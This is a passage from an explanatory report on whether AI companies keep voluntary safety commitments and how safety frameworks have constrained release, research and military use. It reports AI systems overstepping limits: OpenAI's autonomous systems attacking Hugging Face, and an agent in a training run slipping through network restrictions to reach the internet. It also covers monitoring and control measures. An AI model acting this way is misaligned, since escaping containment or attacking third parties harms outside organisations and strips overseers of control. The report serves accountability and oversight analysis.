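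Researchers can learn more by studying frequent events, such as how a team responds when a model fails a safety test. Kaptein's results suggest asking about the managers closest to the work, who decide whether to report the failure, repeat the test or quietly change the pass mark. An outside body could also put the two survey questions about honest management to an AI lab's staff anonymously every year and see whether the answers change as a major release approaches.

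## Do AI companies keep their voluntary safety commitments?

AI companies have made two large sets of safety promises to governments, one to the White House in 2023 and one at a summit in Seoul in 2024. Both texts are public and list specific actions, so outsiders can check them more easily than a slogan. The leading companies can show that they have done much of what they promised, but it is harder to tell whether they did it because of the promises.

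### What the companies promised

In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed to eight commitments with the Biden administration. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (The White House, 2023), which lists the commitments, includes no penalties. The companies intended to follow them until regulations covered the same issues.

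Some of the commitments name specific actions. The companies promised to red-team their models, which means having testers attack them to find weaknesses, and to pay attention to five listed kinds of risk, including biological weapons and a model's ability to copy itself. They also promised to protect unreleased model weights, the learned numbers that let anyone who copies them run the model, and to limit access to staff whose jobs required it.

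Other commitments are too open-ended for anyone to say when a company has broken them. The companies agreed to "work toward" sharing information, and they committed "generally" to advancing privacy and protecting children.

Commitments that mentioned particular models covered only those more powerful overall than any model already released, including GPT-4. Read literally, they let a company release a model exactly as capable as GPT-4 without testing it. According to Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, the September version instead covered any model more powerful than the company's own best.

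In May 2024 sixteen companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments with the British and South Korean governments, and four more joined later. Unlike the White House commitments, these included a deadline. According to AGORA's archived copy, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each company would publish a safety framework for severe risks by the next summit, held in France in February 2025. The framework had to set thresholds at which a risk would be intolerable and explain what the company would do if a model reached one. In the extreme, the companies promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

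That is a strong promise for a company to sign, but each company sets its own thresholds and decides whether a model has crossed them. Companies may also change their approach if they publicly explain why. They may withhold information that would increase risk, as well as commercial secrets if disclosing them would harm the company more than it would benefit the public.

### How a promise becomes a score

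Wang and colleagues scored all sixteen companies that signed the White House commitments, using what each had published by the end of 2024. They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, each based on a passage from the original text. A company earned a point if its own documents, not press reports or leaks, showed that it had done what the passage described.

The commitment on model weights, for example, became three questions:

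| Company | Secure storage | Program to detect insider threats | Access only for staff who need it | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1 | 1 | 0 | 67% |
| OpenAI | 1 | 0 | 1 | 67% |
| Amazon | 1 | 0 | 0 | 33% |
| Google | 0 | 0 | 1 | 33% |
| Meta | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% |

Anthropic earned its first point for describing security measures such as two-party controls, and its second for mentioning an insider risk program in its Responsible Scaling Policy. It missed the third because the policy covered tools for managing access without specifically stating that they restricted access to the weights. Anthropic may well have restricted access without saying so publicly.

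The average score across all 30 questions was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83.3%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 76.7%, while Apple came last with 13.3%. Weight security had the lowest average of the eight commitments. Wang and colleagues report that average as 17%, with eleven companies at zero, including the data-analysis company Palantir. But their detailed table gives Palantir all three points, which would make the average 23%, still the lowest of the eight, with ten companies at zero.

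The highest average, 92%, was for labelling AI-generated audio and images, but it overstates compliance because companies with no models that generate either automatically received all four points. A company with no such models that did nothing else would have scored four points out of 30, or 13.3%, the same as Apple.

Two researchers scored every answer separately, and the whole team then settled their disagreements. The two researchers had agreed on 76% of the 480 answers, but choosing scores by coin toss would have produced agreement on about half. Wang and colleagues blame much of the disagreement on the vague wording of the commitments.

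### What a point measures

A company earns a point by disclosing something, so one that guards its weights well but says nothing about it scores zero. Only one of the eight commitments required public reporting. Companies can also have good reasons for silence, since a detailed description of a lab's security could help a thief. Wang and colleagues reply that at least one company disclosed something on each of the security questions, so the others could probably say more without much danger.

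Some companies may also have scored zero because the commitment hardly applied to them. Meta was publishing the weights of its main models for anyone to download, so it had less to protect than OpenAI. Several other signatories mostly didn't develop models.

A company can also earn points for things it would have done without any promise. All sixteen reported what their models could do, which also helps them sell the models. The first seven signatories averaged 69%, compared with 45% for the eight that joined in September. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories' existing practices fitted the commitments better. Without scores from before 2023, or from similar companies that never signed, nobody can tell how much of the 53% is due to the commitments.

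Companies also did not lose points for conduct that worked against a commitment. Meta got the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-protection organizations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The researchers chose this generous rule to keep the scoring consistent, but it means a company can score high despite quite bad conduct.

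The companies' own accounts of their compliance are even more generous. Meta said it had met the commitment on information sharing by publishing material about its models, but Wang and colleagues gave credit only for sharing information that was not already public. Salesforce cited its bug bounty, which rewards outsiders for reporting flaws, but did not specify that it covered the company's AI systems. Anthropic more usefully published a page that matches each of its commitments to the actions it has taken, so readers can at least see what the company thinks it promised.

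### Who published a safety framework?

Compliance with the Seoul deadline is simpler to check, because companies had committed to publish a framework by February 2025. *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, showed that twelve of the twenty signatories had published one by March 2025. Of the other eight, six had published nothing, IBM had summarized its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices.

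*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) counted eight of the twenty signatories as still not having published a safety framework in November 2025, including all three Chinese signatories. In June 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale technological risks, checked nine leading companies for its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026). Of the seven that had signed at Seoul, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published frameworks, but Mistral and Z.ai, which signed as Zhipu, had not, sixteen months after the deadline. The other two, DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud, had neither signed nor published.

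The timing suggests that the promise made in Seoul had some effect. Anthropic and OpenAI already had frameworks when they signed, so the promise didn't prompt those. But Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published their first ones in February 2025, when the deadline arrived. They might have done so eventually anyway, since regulation was coming in Europe, but it would be a strange coincidence for all three to pick the same month.

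The documents that the companies produced in time varied a great deal. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, found that most of the original sixteen signatories had failed to keep some part of the promise. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria.

Its marks for outside audits show why a published framework can still leave readers unsure what outsiders will check, if anything. G42, a technology company in the United Arab Emirates, scored 90% for promising annual external audits of its compliance. Anthropic scored 75% for roughly annual reviews that covered whether it had followed its procedures but not whether they worked. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI each scored 10% because they mentioned outside expertise without committing to an independent audit.

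### Late and missing reports

xAI met the Seoul deadline with a draft and promised a revised version within three months. It then missed its own date of 10 May 2025, as Wiggers (2025), in *xAI’s promised safety report is MIA*, reported. The draft had two larger problems, according to All Global News' *xAI's promised safety report is MIA*. It applied only to future models that xAI was not yet developing, and it did not explain how the company would identify and carry out measures to reduce risk, which the Seoul text specifically required. The company had a framework to show for the deadline, but one that restricted none of its existing models.

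Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 and called it experimental. It published the model card, which usually describes a model's limits and safety tests, only about three weeks later, and critics complained that the card contained little detail. That August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google replied that it was honouring them and that outside testers, including the UK AI Security Institute, had examined the model.

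Under the White House text, Google had committed to publishing a report on every significant new public release within its scope, with no exception for releases a company calls experimental. But neither that text nor the Seoul commitments set a deadline for the report on a particular model. Google's critics could therefore show that the card came after the release, but not that Google had missed a deadline. Their complaint was still reasonable, because a safety report is most useful before large numbers of people start using the model.

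A similar gap affects models that companies use internally before release. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that outside testing "was only completed after some period of broad internal use". The Seoul signatories promised to assess risks before deploying a model, but the text does not specify whether giving it to their own staff counts as deployment.

### Grades from a panel of experts

The AI Safety Index covers more than formal promises. For the summer 2026 edition, the Future of Life Institute collected evidence on 37 indicators in six areas and gave it to seven outside experts. Each expert graded the companies in the areas they knew and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute then averaged the grades.

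| Company | Overall | Information sharing | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B+ | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | B− | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | B− | D |
| Meta | D+ | D+ | F |
| Z.ai | D− | D | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | D | F |
| xAI | F | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F | D− | F |
| Mistral | F | D− | F |

"Existential safety" covers a company's plans and research for controlling AI that could match or exceed human abilities. Every company got a lower grade for this than for sharing information. Anthropic had the widest gap, with a B+ for sharing information and a D+ for existential safety, which suggests that a lab can be fairly open about its work without having a convincing plan for the most serious risks.

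Five of the nine companies answered an optional 35-question survey: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no written requirement to notify any outside body of serious incidents. Anthropic and Meta said they had put most of their safety frameworks into practice, but the institute could not verify individual claims and had to assume that official reports were truthful.

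The index also mixes safety practices with opinions about policy. One indicator is whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it would be safe. A company could reasonably reject that call and still test its models carefully. Grades are also hard to compare across editions. OpenAI fell from C+ in winter 2025 to C in summer 2026, but the institute had added two indicators and a new reviewer between the two editions.

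Still, both the index and Wang and colleagues put Anthropic, OpenAI and Google well ahead of Meta. It is mildly reassuring that such different methods agree, but both depend heavily on what the companies publish, so a lab with a large communications team and average security could do well on either.

Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) stressed another of the panel's findings, that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause development. An audit that checks only whether a company follows its current framework would miss this, and a company can raise its compliance score on such an audit by promising less.

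### Does precise wording help?

Wang and colleagues recommend that governments ask for precise promises. They did not test whether companies keep precise promises better than vague ones, but their scores allow a rough comparison.

| Promise to the White House | Wording | Companies with the point, out of 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Advance AI safety research | Vague | 12 |
| Protect children | Vague | 11 |
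| Advance privacy | Vague | 10 |
| Empower trust and safety teams | Vague | 2 |
| Join a forum on safety standards | Precise | 16 |
| Include AI in an existing bug bounty | Precise | 7 |
| Red-team for all the listed risks | Precise | 2 |
| Run a program to detect insider threats | Precise | 2 |

Companies score somewhat worse on precise promises here, but this is poor evidence that precision makes them less likely to comply. Almost any relevant project can satisfy "advance AI safety research", and the researchers set a low bar when the wording was vague. Some precise promises are also harder to keep than others. Every company met the promise to join a forum, since joining the US AI Safety Institute Consortium was enough. Testing a model for every listed risk takes specialists and time, and only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they had done it.

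Red-teaming allows a slightly fairer comparison because the subject stays the same. Eight companies showed that they had used outside testers and seven that they had used their own, but only two showed that their tests covered the whole list. Fewer companies could show that they had met the more detailed demand, so a government that had asked only for "red-teaming" would have recorded a much better result from the same conduct.

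The Seoul deadline is the best evidence that precise commitments can change what companies do, because several companies published their safety frameworks in the month it fell due. Still, eight of the twenty signatories missed the deadline and had not published nine months later. The precise wording made this failure easy to see but gave no one the power to act on it.

*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) uses a three-part test of accountability that applies here: outsiders must be able to observe what an organization does, a competent body must be able to demand an explanation, and that body must be able to impose consequences. Precise promises mainly help outsiders observe, and only where the company publishes the evidence or lets someone in to inspect it. The US government has begun to press for outside inspection. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford,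 2026) reports that a White House task force has given developers of the most advanced models until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors.

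## Have written safety rules stopped or delayed risky AI research?

Safety frameworks should be better than slogans at stopping dangerous work, because they describe a danger in advance and tie it to a required response. So far they have mostly changed how companies release models. The clearest interruptions of research itself came at OpenAI in 2026, and the company ordered them largely in response to incidents.

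### From a test result to a decision

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on 8 July, shows how a framework deals with biological and chemical weapons.

Anthropic's policy starts with a capability threshold, which in this case is the ability to significantly help people with an undergraduate science background make and use a weapon capable of catastrophic damage. Testers then try to find out whether a model has this ability. Their results are often inconclusive, so in October 2024 Anthropic began requiring a positive case that a model was well short of a threshold, which meant that an unclear result counted against the model.

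A model past the threshold needs safeguards. Anthropic's include filters that block dangerous conversations, access controls for trusted users exempt from the filters, and security measures that make the model harder to steal. The company's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the risk assessment is adequate and whether development and release can go ahead.

Finally, the same two people propose changes to the rules, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic only has to publish a new version by the day it takes effect, so it could announce a weaker rule and rely on it the same day.

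Some frameworks limit only the release of a model, while others also limit the research that produces it. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* includes commitments to halt development if a dangerous ability appears before the safeguards are ready. These commitments protect against more risks than limits on release, because thieves can steal an unreleased model, staff can misuse it, and a model that can use a computer may do damage during training. They also place a greater burden on the company, because they delay the next model too.

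The frameworks of the three leading labs differ most in how they treat research. Google DeepMind's entry comes from the September 2025 third edition of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, and OpenAI's comes from the April 2025 edition of its *Preparedness Framework*.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Capability thresholds for weapons, sabotage by AI and automated research | "High" and "Critical" capability levels | "Critical Capability Levels" |
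| Limit on release | Keep protections at least as strong as those of 2025 | No release at High until safeguards sufficiently minimize the risk | Review of a written safety argument first |
| Limit on research | Delay only in certain competitive situations | Safeguards during development at Critical | The same review before large-scale internal use of models with advanced AI research abilities |
| Who decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leadership, advised by an internal safety group | Internal councils |

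OpenAI's written rules set the firmest limit on research, because they require safeguards during the development of a model rated Critical, whether or not the company plans to release it. But the company's leaders can reject the safety group's advice, subject to oversight by a board committee, and also judge when a risk is "sufficiently" small.

All three companies also make some allowance for competition, although Anthropic previously did not. OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Google DeepMind presents its security levels as recommendations for the whole industry, arguing that one lab's precautions achieve little if others take none.

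### How Anthropic's promise to pause became conditional

Anthropic's original policy of September 2023 committed the company to pausing regardless of what its rivals did. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the policy as saying that its system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if progress outruns the company's ability to follow its safety procedures. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI, confirms that the commitment covered both development and release.

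Anthropic's Version 3.0, published on 24 February 2026, removed that promise. The policy now separates what Anthropic expects to do regardless of other companies from more ambitious industry-wide recommendations, which it "cannot commit to following" on its own. Many of the strictest measures are among the recommendations. For example, Anthropic recommends that any developer whose AI can automate AI research should be able to withstand hackers backed by leading states. For that stage, Anthropic itself plans to complete "moonshot" research projects on security, keep detailed logs of its AI development and publish reports on the risks.

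Anthropic still promises to delay development in two situations, both involving models that cross its threshold for automated AI research. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will wait until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

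Neither promise covers a close race in which one competitor is careless. That situation seems likely, and it is also the one in which Anthropic would lose most by stopping. In April 2026 the company added a note that it might pause in other cases too. In the current text it promises that it "would strongly consider" doing so, which leaves the decision entirely to Anthropic.

Anthropic's reason is that if a careful lab stopped alone, the labs with the weakest protections would set the pace, which is a version of the argument for staying at the frontier. In a statement to Business Insider, the company also blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*.

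Critics reply that people had relied on the old promise. In a discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* on the forum LessWrong, one commenter recalled more than a dozen times when Anthropic employees had described the policy as binding the company to a mast, as Odysseus was bound to resist the Sirens. They had contrasted it with vaguer promises about not advancing AI capabilities and invited the commenter to hold Anthropic to it. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders concluded that Anthropic had broken its commitments, and that some now consider any lab's safety commitments worthless.

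The timing makes Anthropic's change harder to defend, though its argument is coherent. Anthropic acknowledged that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen", so it gave up the promise before keeping it required a major sacrifice. A promise to stop even if rivals continue matters only when they do continue, and Anthropic dropped it for most of those cases.

The new policy did add some useful duties. Anthropic must publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months and admit when it considers a risk significant in absolute terms. If its case for going ahead relies heavily on risks that other companies already create, the board and the trust must both approve the report. These rules make it harder for executives to use a rival as an excuse without telling anyone, but they will not stop a project by themselves.

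### Three restricted releases

The table applies the four checks for whether a text constrained a company to the best-known cases of restraint.

| Case | What it limited | Text came first | Text ruled the option out | Company gave something up | Other causes not enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-2, 2019 | Release | Yes | No | A little | Unclear |
| Anthropic's stronger safeguards, May 2025 | Release and security | Yes | Yes | Yes | Probably |
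| Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Release | No specific rule | No | Yes | Unclear |
| OpenAI's pauses, August 2026 | Research | Yes | Partly | Yes | Only for some measures |
| OpenAI's pause, September 2026 | Research | Partly | Partly | Yes | No |

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that wrote unusually fluent text for its time, but published only a small version. OpenAI feared that people would use the full model to produce deceptive or abusive text on a large scale. It released larger versions over the following months and published the full model that November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

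OpenAI linked its decision to withhold the full GPT-2 model in February 2019 to its 2018 charter, which predicted that safety concerns would reduce how much the company published. The charter may have made caution easier to explain, but it didn't forbid publication or set a threshold for withholding a model, so OpenAI could have released the full model without breaking it. OpenAI also had no commercial product at the time, so it lost little revenue by waiting, and it continued its research on larger models.

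Anthropic's safeguards of May 2025 are much better evidence that a written rule worked. When the company released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May, it applied a set of protections called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) for the first time. Its testers had not established that the model crossed the weapons threshold, but they could not rule it out, and the October 2024 rule required the stronger protections in that case.

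The rule predated the model and barred Anthropic from releasing it with only the old protections. The new filters took engineering work and computing power, and such filters also block some harmless questions. No law required them at the time, and the company was not forced to act by an accident. Anthropic might have added some protection anyway, but the policy explains why it added this set, for this model, before anyone had shown that the model was dangerous.

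However, Anthropic narrowed the security part of the standard on 14 May, eight days before the release. The previous version had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state from the attackers it covered. The new one excluded both sophisticated insiders in general and insiders compromised by a state. Anthropic argued that the main danger was large numbers of users getting around the filters, and that few employees would be capable of stealing the model. This argument is reasonable, but it would be more convincing if Anthropic had made it well before it had to meet the standard. The rule also applied to a model that Anthropic had already trained, so it set conditions for the release and did not stop any research.

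The restraint was greater with Claude Mythos Preview, but no rule seems to have required it. Anthropic gave the model only to selected partners in April 2026 because of its hacking abilities. None of the thresholds in the current Responsible Scaling Policy concerns hacking by users, and the list of changes since April does not mention removing one.

The restriction probably reduced Anthropic's sales. On 9 June it launched a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, for general use, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. The two-month gap looks like a real delay for safety, which gave defenders time to repair their software. The company's broad mission may have influenced the decision, and so may fear of blame for a wave of attacks, but neither would be evidence that a safety framework worked. The case shows that a company can restrain itself without a rule, but also that,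 without one, it could have decided differently and not had to explain a breach.

### OpenAI stops some of its research

OpenAI's measures of August 2026 went further, because they interrupted model development. OpenAI gave two reasons for them in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August. Its autonomous systems had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Separately, early evidence suggested that an upcoming model, Astra, might meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity in the Preparedness Framework.

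Some of the restrictions were clearly a reaction to the attack. Immediately afterwards, OpenAI suspended research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then let individual projects resume as they met new security requirements.

The company also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In this stage of training, a model tries many actions and learns from rewards. When OpenAI made the announcement, its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold while staff tested the model's behaviour and the safeguards on a smaller scale.

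On 7 August OpenAI determined that Astra might have Critical abilities, and then required monitoring whenever anyone used Astra with tools, including outside training and testing. It also applied its strictest security standard to all work involving Astra, and a significant number of projects remained paused until they could meet it. The framework already required safeguards during the development of a Critical model, so this written rule probably affected research.

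The rule's role in the two-week pause is less clear. The framework did not specify a pause of any length, and the attack alone might have led to one. OpenAI mentions both developments together and describes its new approach as going beyond the framework. Whatever caused the pause, OpenAI reported "great cost and delays to frontier research" and estimated that monitoring would use about 20% as much computing power as the work it checked.

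Anthropic decided that it did not need to pause. It pointed to a 186-page risk report and argued that its most capable models could continue safely while its safeguards held, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) noted that both companies were slowing some releases or offering them to selected partners first, but neither was stopping. A lab with better safeguards would have less reason to pause, so Anthropic's decision is not by itself evidence of carelessness, but outsiders had to rely mainly on the company's own assessment of its safeguards.

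OpenAI's next pause followed another failure, on 20 September, when an AI agent in a training run got onto the public internet through a gap in the company's network restrictions and used a public chatbot service. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reports that OpenAI stopped the run, then suspended all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models until it could confirm the repair and do further security testing. Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) dates the restart to 1 October, after 11 days. OpenAI has since barred internet access during frontier training, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*.

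A document written before the incident seems to have shaped this response to it. OpenAI had prepared a safety case, a structured argument for why the work was safe, which assumed that the model could not reach the live internet. The incident showed that this assumption was false, so the argument for continuing no longer held. Without the document, managers might have treated the episode as a minor network fault and stopped only that run.

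No published rule required OpenAI to stop everything, though. Eight days into the episode, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that companies should have to document safety before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, but also called full safety cases an "aspirational north star". If OpenAI makes this practice a firm rule, a failed assumption will automatically stop the work, and a future pause will be much better evidence that a written rule constrained the company. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, at least treats research, internal use and public release as separate stages with separate safeguards.

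### When AI speeds up AI research

Anthropic's threshold for automated research is the most important test of its rewritten policy so far, because the company announced in November 2026 that it had reached that threshold. The danger is that AI could improve AI so quickly that it reaches every other threshold before anyone has prepared.

A company crosses the threshold if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. It also crosses the threshold if it observes or expects AI progress at twice the normal rate and automation is plausibly responsible for much of the increase. The normal rate is the fastest sustained progress that Anthropic saw before AI contributed significantly, or the rate it would otherwise expect, whichever is higher.

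Doubling the rate of progress here means making two years' progress in one. If computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, together they amount to a ninefold improvement. A company would then need an 81-fold improvement (9 × 9) in one year, rather than an 18-fold one (9 × 2).

The company adjusted this definition in July 2026 to clarify that the threshold does not apply if overall progress is steady or slowing, even if progress would be dramatically slower without AI. Anthropic wanted to capture the start of runaway self-improvement and admitted that this had "proven difficult to operationalize". That is fair, but the company was still deciding what the threshold should measure a few months before it was triggered.

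In August, Anthropic wrote in the public version of a risk report that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate was just below 2, and it thought this was more likely too high than too low, but it considered a speed-up above 2 plausible. METR read the private version and calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators. It considered the public wording an understatement and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

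The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in the estimate. But the policy attaches consequences to a factor of 2, so the wording mattered, and "not yet" sounded much more reassuring than the evidence justified.

On 5 November METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) went further, reporting that most of the METR staff involved judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Both METR and Anthropic researchers remained quite uncertain about how to interpret the evidence. Five days later, Anthropic stated in an amended S-1 that it had met the threshold. It based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, rather than on its observations of current models.

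Crossing the threshold did not require Anthropic to stop, but it did require outside review of any risk report that covers such a model and omits information a safety researcher would consider important. The company's plans for stronger security, logging and testing also began to apply, as did the two conditional promises to delay. Neither promise is likely to cause a delay, because Anthropic would first need either clear evidence of a lead or strong evidence that all its close competitors are careful.

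In March 2025, Anthropic set a threshold for AI that dramatically accelerates progress and tied it to required safeguards. It still promised then not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, so a similar finding would probably have forced it to have them ready or pause. In 2026, such a finding mainly leads to more planning, reporting and review. The comparison is not exact because the wording of the threshold has changed since 2025.

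### Who can check from inside?

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a model just before release could not have caught problems like the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo, which evaluates AI models for deceptive behaviour, wants assessors to work inside the labs with the same access as employees.

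Anthropic and OpenAI both promised something like this in September 2026. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had begun work with employee-like access. Outsiders are meant to examine evidence too sensitive to publish and then publish their conclusions. In November, OpenAI named Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as its assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* set out their terms in some detail.

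| Assessor and company | Access | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people, with company equipment and internal tools | Anthropic can require redactions but cannot veto conclusions |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months | OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information; restrictions on using what employees say |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks, with "a handful" of models | OpenAI can request redactions; no published results on models used only inside the company |

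METR has the broadest access of the three. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, stresses that Anthropic cannot block METR's conclusions, while EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) notes that the company can require redactions. In the November assessment, Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR could freely publish its main conclusions and disclose that important evidence was missing, but readers had to take much of the reasoning on trust.

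Transluce's restriction is more serious for research. It may examine at least one internal model but can publish results only about released models, and outsiders know least about the internal ones. Its full findings will go to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which could act on them. Transluce describes its access as "not comparable" to that of an employee, and OpenAI decides whether to grant its requests for more access.

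*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) explains that Apollo cannot publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. OpenAI may not request a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can also tell readers when a refusal to confirm something has limited its conclusions, which makes it hard for OpenAI to hide that it has withheld evidence.

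Critics quickly compared these terms with the "employee-like access" that Altman had promised in September. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that no assessor could read the company's internal Slack messages and that only two seemed able to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that such assessments have no standard yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. Mowshowitz credits OpenAI with choosing good assessors without being forced to, but concludes that the program does not meet Altman's commitment. That seems right, because although a pilot can reasonably start small, Altman had promised more than a pilot.

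Safety staff inside the company are another check, and their position in the organization affects what they can see and whom they can challenge. Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety* reports that in 2026 Google moved its 90-person AI responsibility team out of DeepMind and into its global affairs division. Critics feared that the team would lose access, independence and some of its ability to detect threats. Distance from the people building the models could conceivably make the team more independent, but global affairs also handles Google's relations with governments, which may put a different pressure on its reviews. The team will also learn less from working beside the researchers.

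In October 2026, OpenAI fired three of its safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. It said they had broken its policies on handling sensitive information, which it called a "breach of trust". The company told the Associated Press that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

The three dispute this account and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak had been the technical contact for two outside evaluators investigating the Hugging Face attack. He said OpenAI objected to how he communicated with METR, although talking to METR was part of his job. In a letter, the three said they feared that the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. Korbak later called Altman's promise of employee-like access an "awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to "quietly walk back".

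Without the investigation's evidence, outsiders cannot tell which account is right. A lab needs to protect confidential information, and its safety researchers are not entitled to share it freely. But Google also cited data security when it fired the engineers who had opposed its border work, and companies can easily apply such rules selectively. OpenAI could reduce the doubt by publishing what its employees may tell an outside assessor without asking permission.

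## What happened to limits on military use at Google and its rivals?

The public record is clearer on military contracts than on research decisions. Google once published a list of military work it would not do. The US Department of Defense later asked Google, OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic to supply AI without such limits, and only Anthropic refused.

### DeepMind's conditions of sale

DeepMind's founders tried from the start to prevent military use of their work. Turner (2026), in *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*, quotes Hassabis as saying that the 2014 agreement to sell the company to Google barred any use of DeepMind's technology for "military or intelligence purposes". Alex Turner was a research scientist at Google DeepMind until he left in June 2026 over its Pentagon work, so he knows the company well but is hardly neutral.

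The founders seem to have given up money for this promise. They turned down an offer from Mark Zuckerberg that would have given them twice as much, according to Obsolete's *AI worker power is near its peak*, doubting that he shared their ethical concerns. Their refusal is evidence that they were sincere, but it did not make the promise enforceable. The agreement is not public, and after the sale Google owned the company to which it had made the promise, so a founder who wanted to enforce it would have had to challenge his own employer.

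The founders also reportedly secured an independent ethics board. Andreas Kirsch, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, writes that the board met once, informally, in 2015 and then effectively lapsed.

DeepMind's managers then spent years negotiating for an independent legal structure for their most sensitive research, according to a Wall Street Journal report excerpted in Slashdot's *Google Unit DeepMind Tried and Failed to Win AI Autonomy From Parent*. The options included a partial spin-out and a legal form used by nonprofit groups (Singh, 2021, *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?*). Google called off the talks in April 2021. An ethics board made up mostly of Google executives would review DeepMind's work instead, which left Google able to end the ban on military use whenever it wanted.

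### Project Maven and the list of forbidden uses

Project Maven was a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage to help choose targets. In 2018 about 4,000 Google employees signed a letter opposing the company's role, and several resigned. Google decided not to renew the contract. The protest also made the company wary of defence work in general, according to the Fortune article *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026).

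Google then published its first AI principles, including a section called "Applications we will not pursue". The company promised not to build or supply AI for weapons meant mainly to "cause or directly facilitate injury to people", or for surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms".

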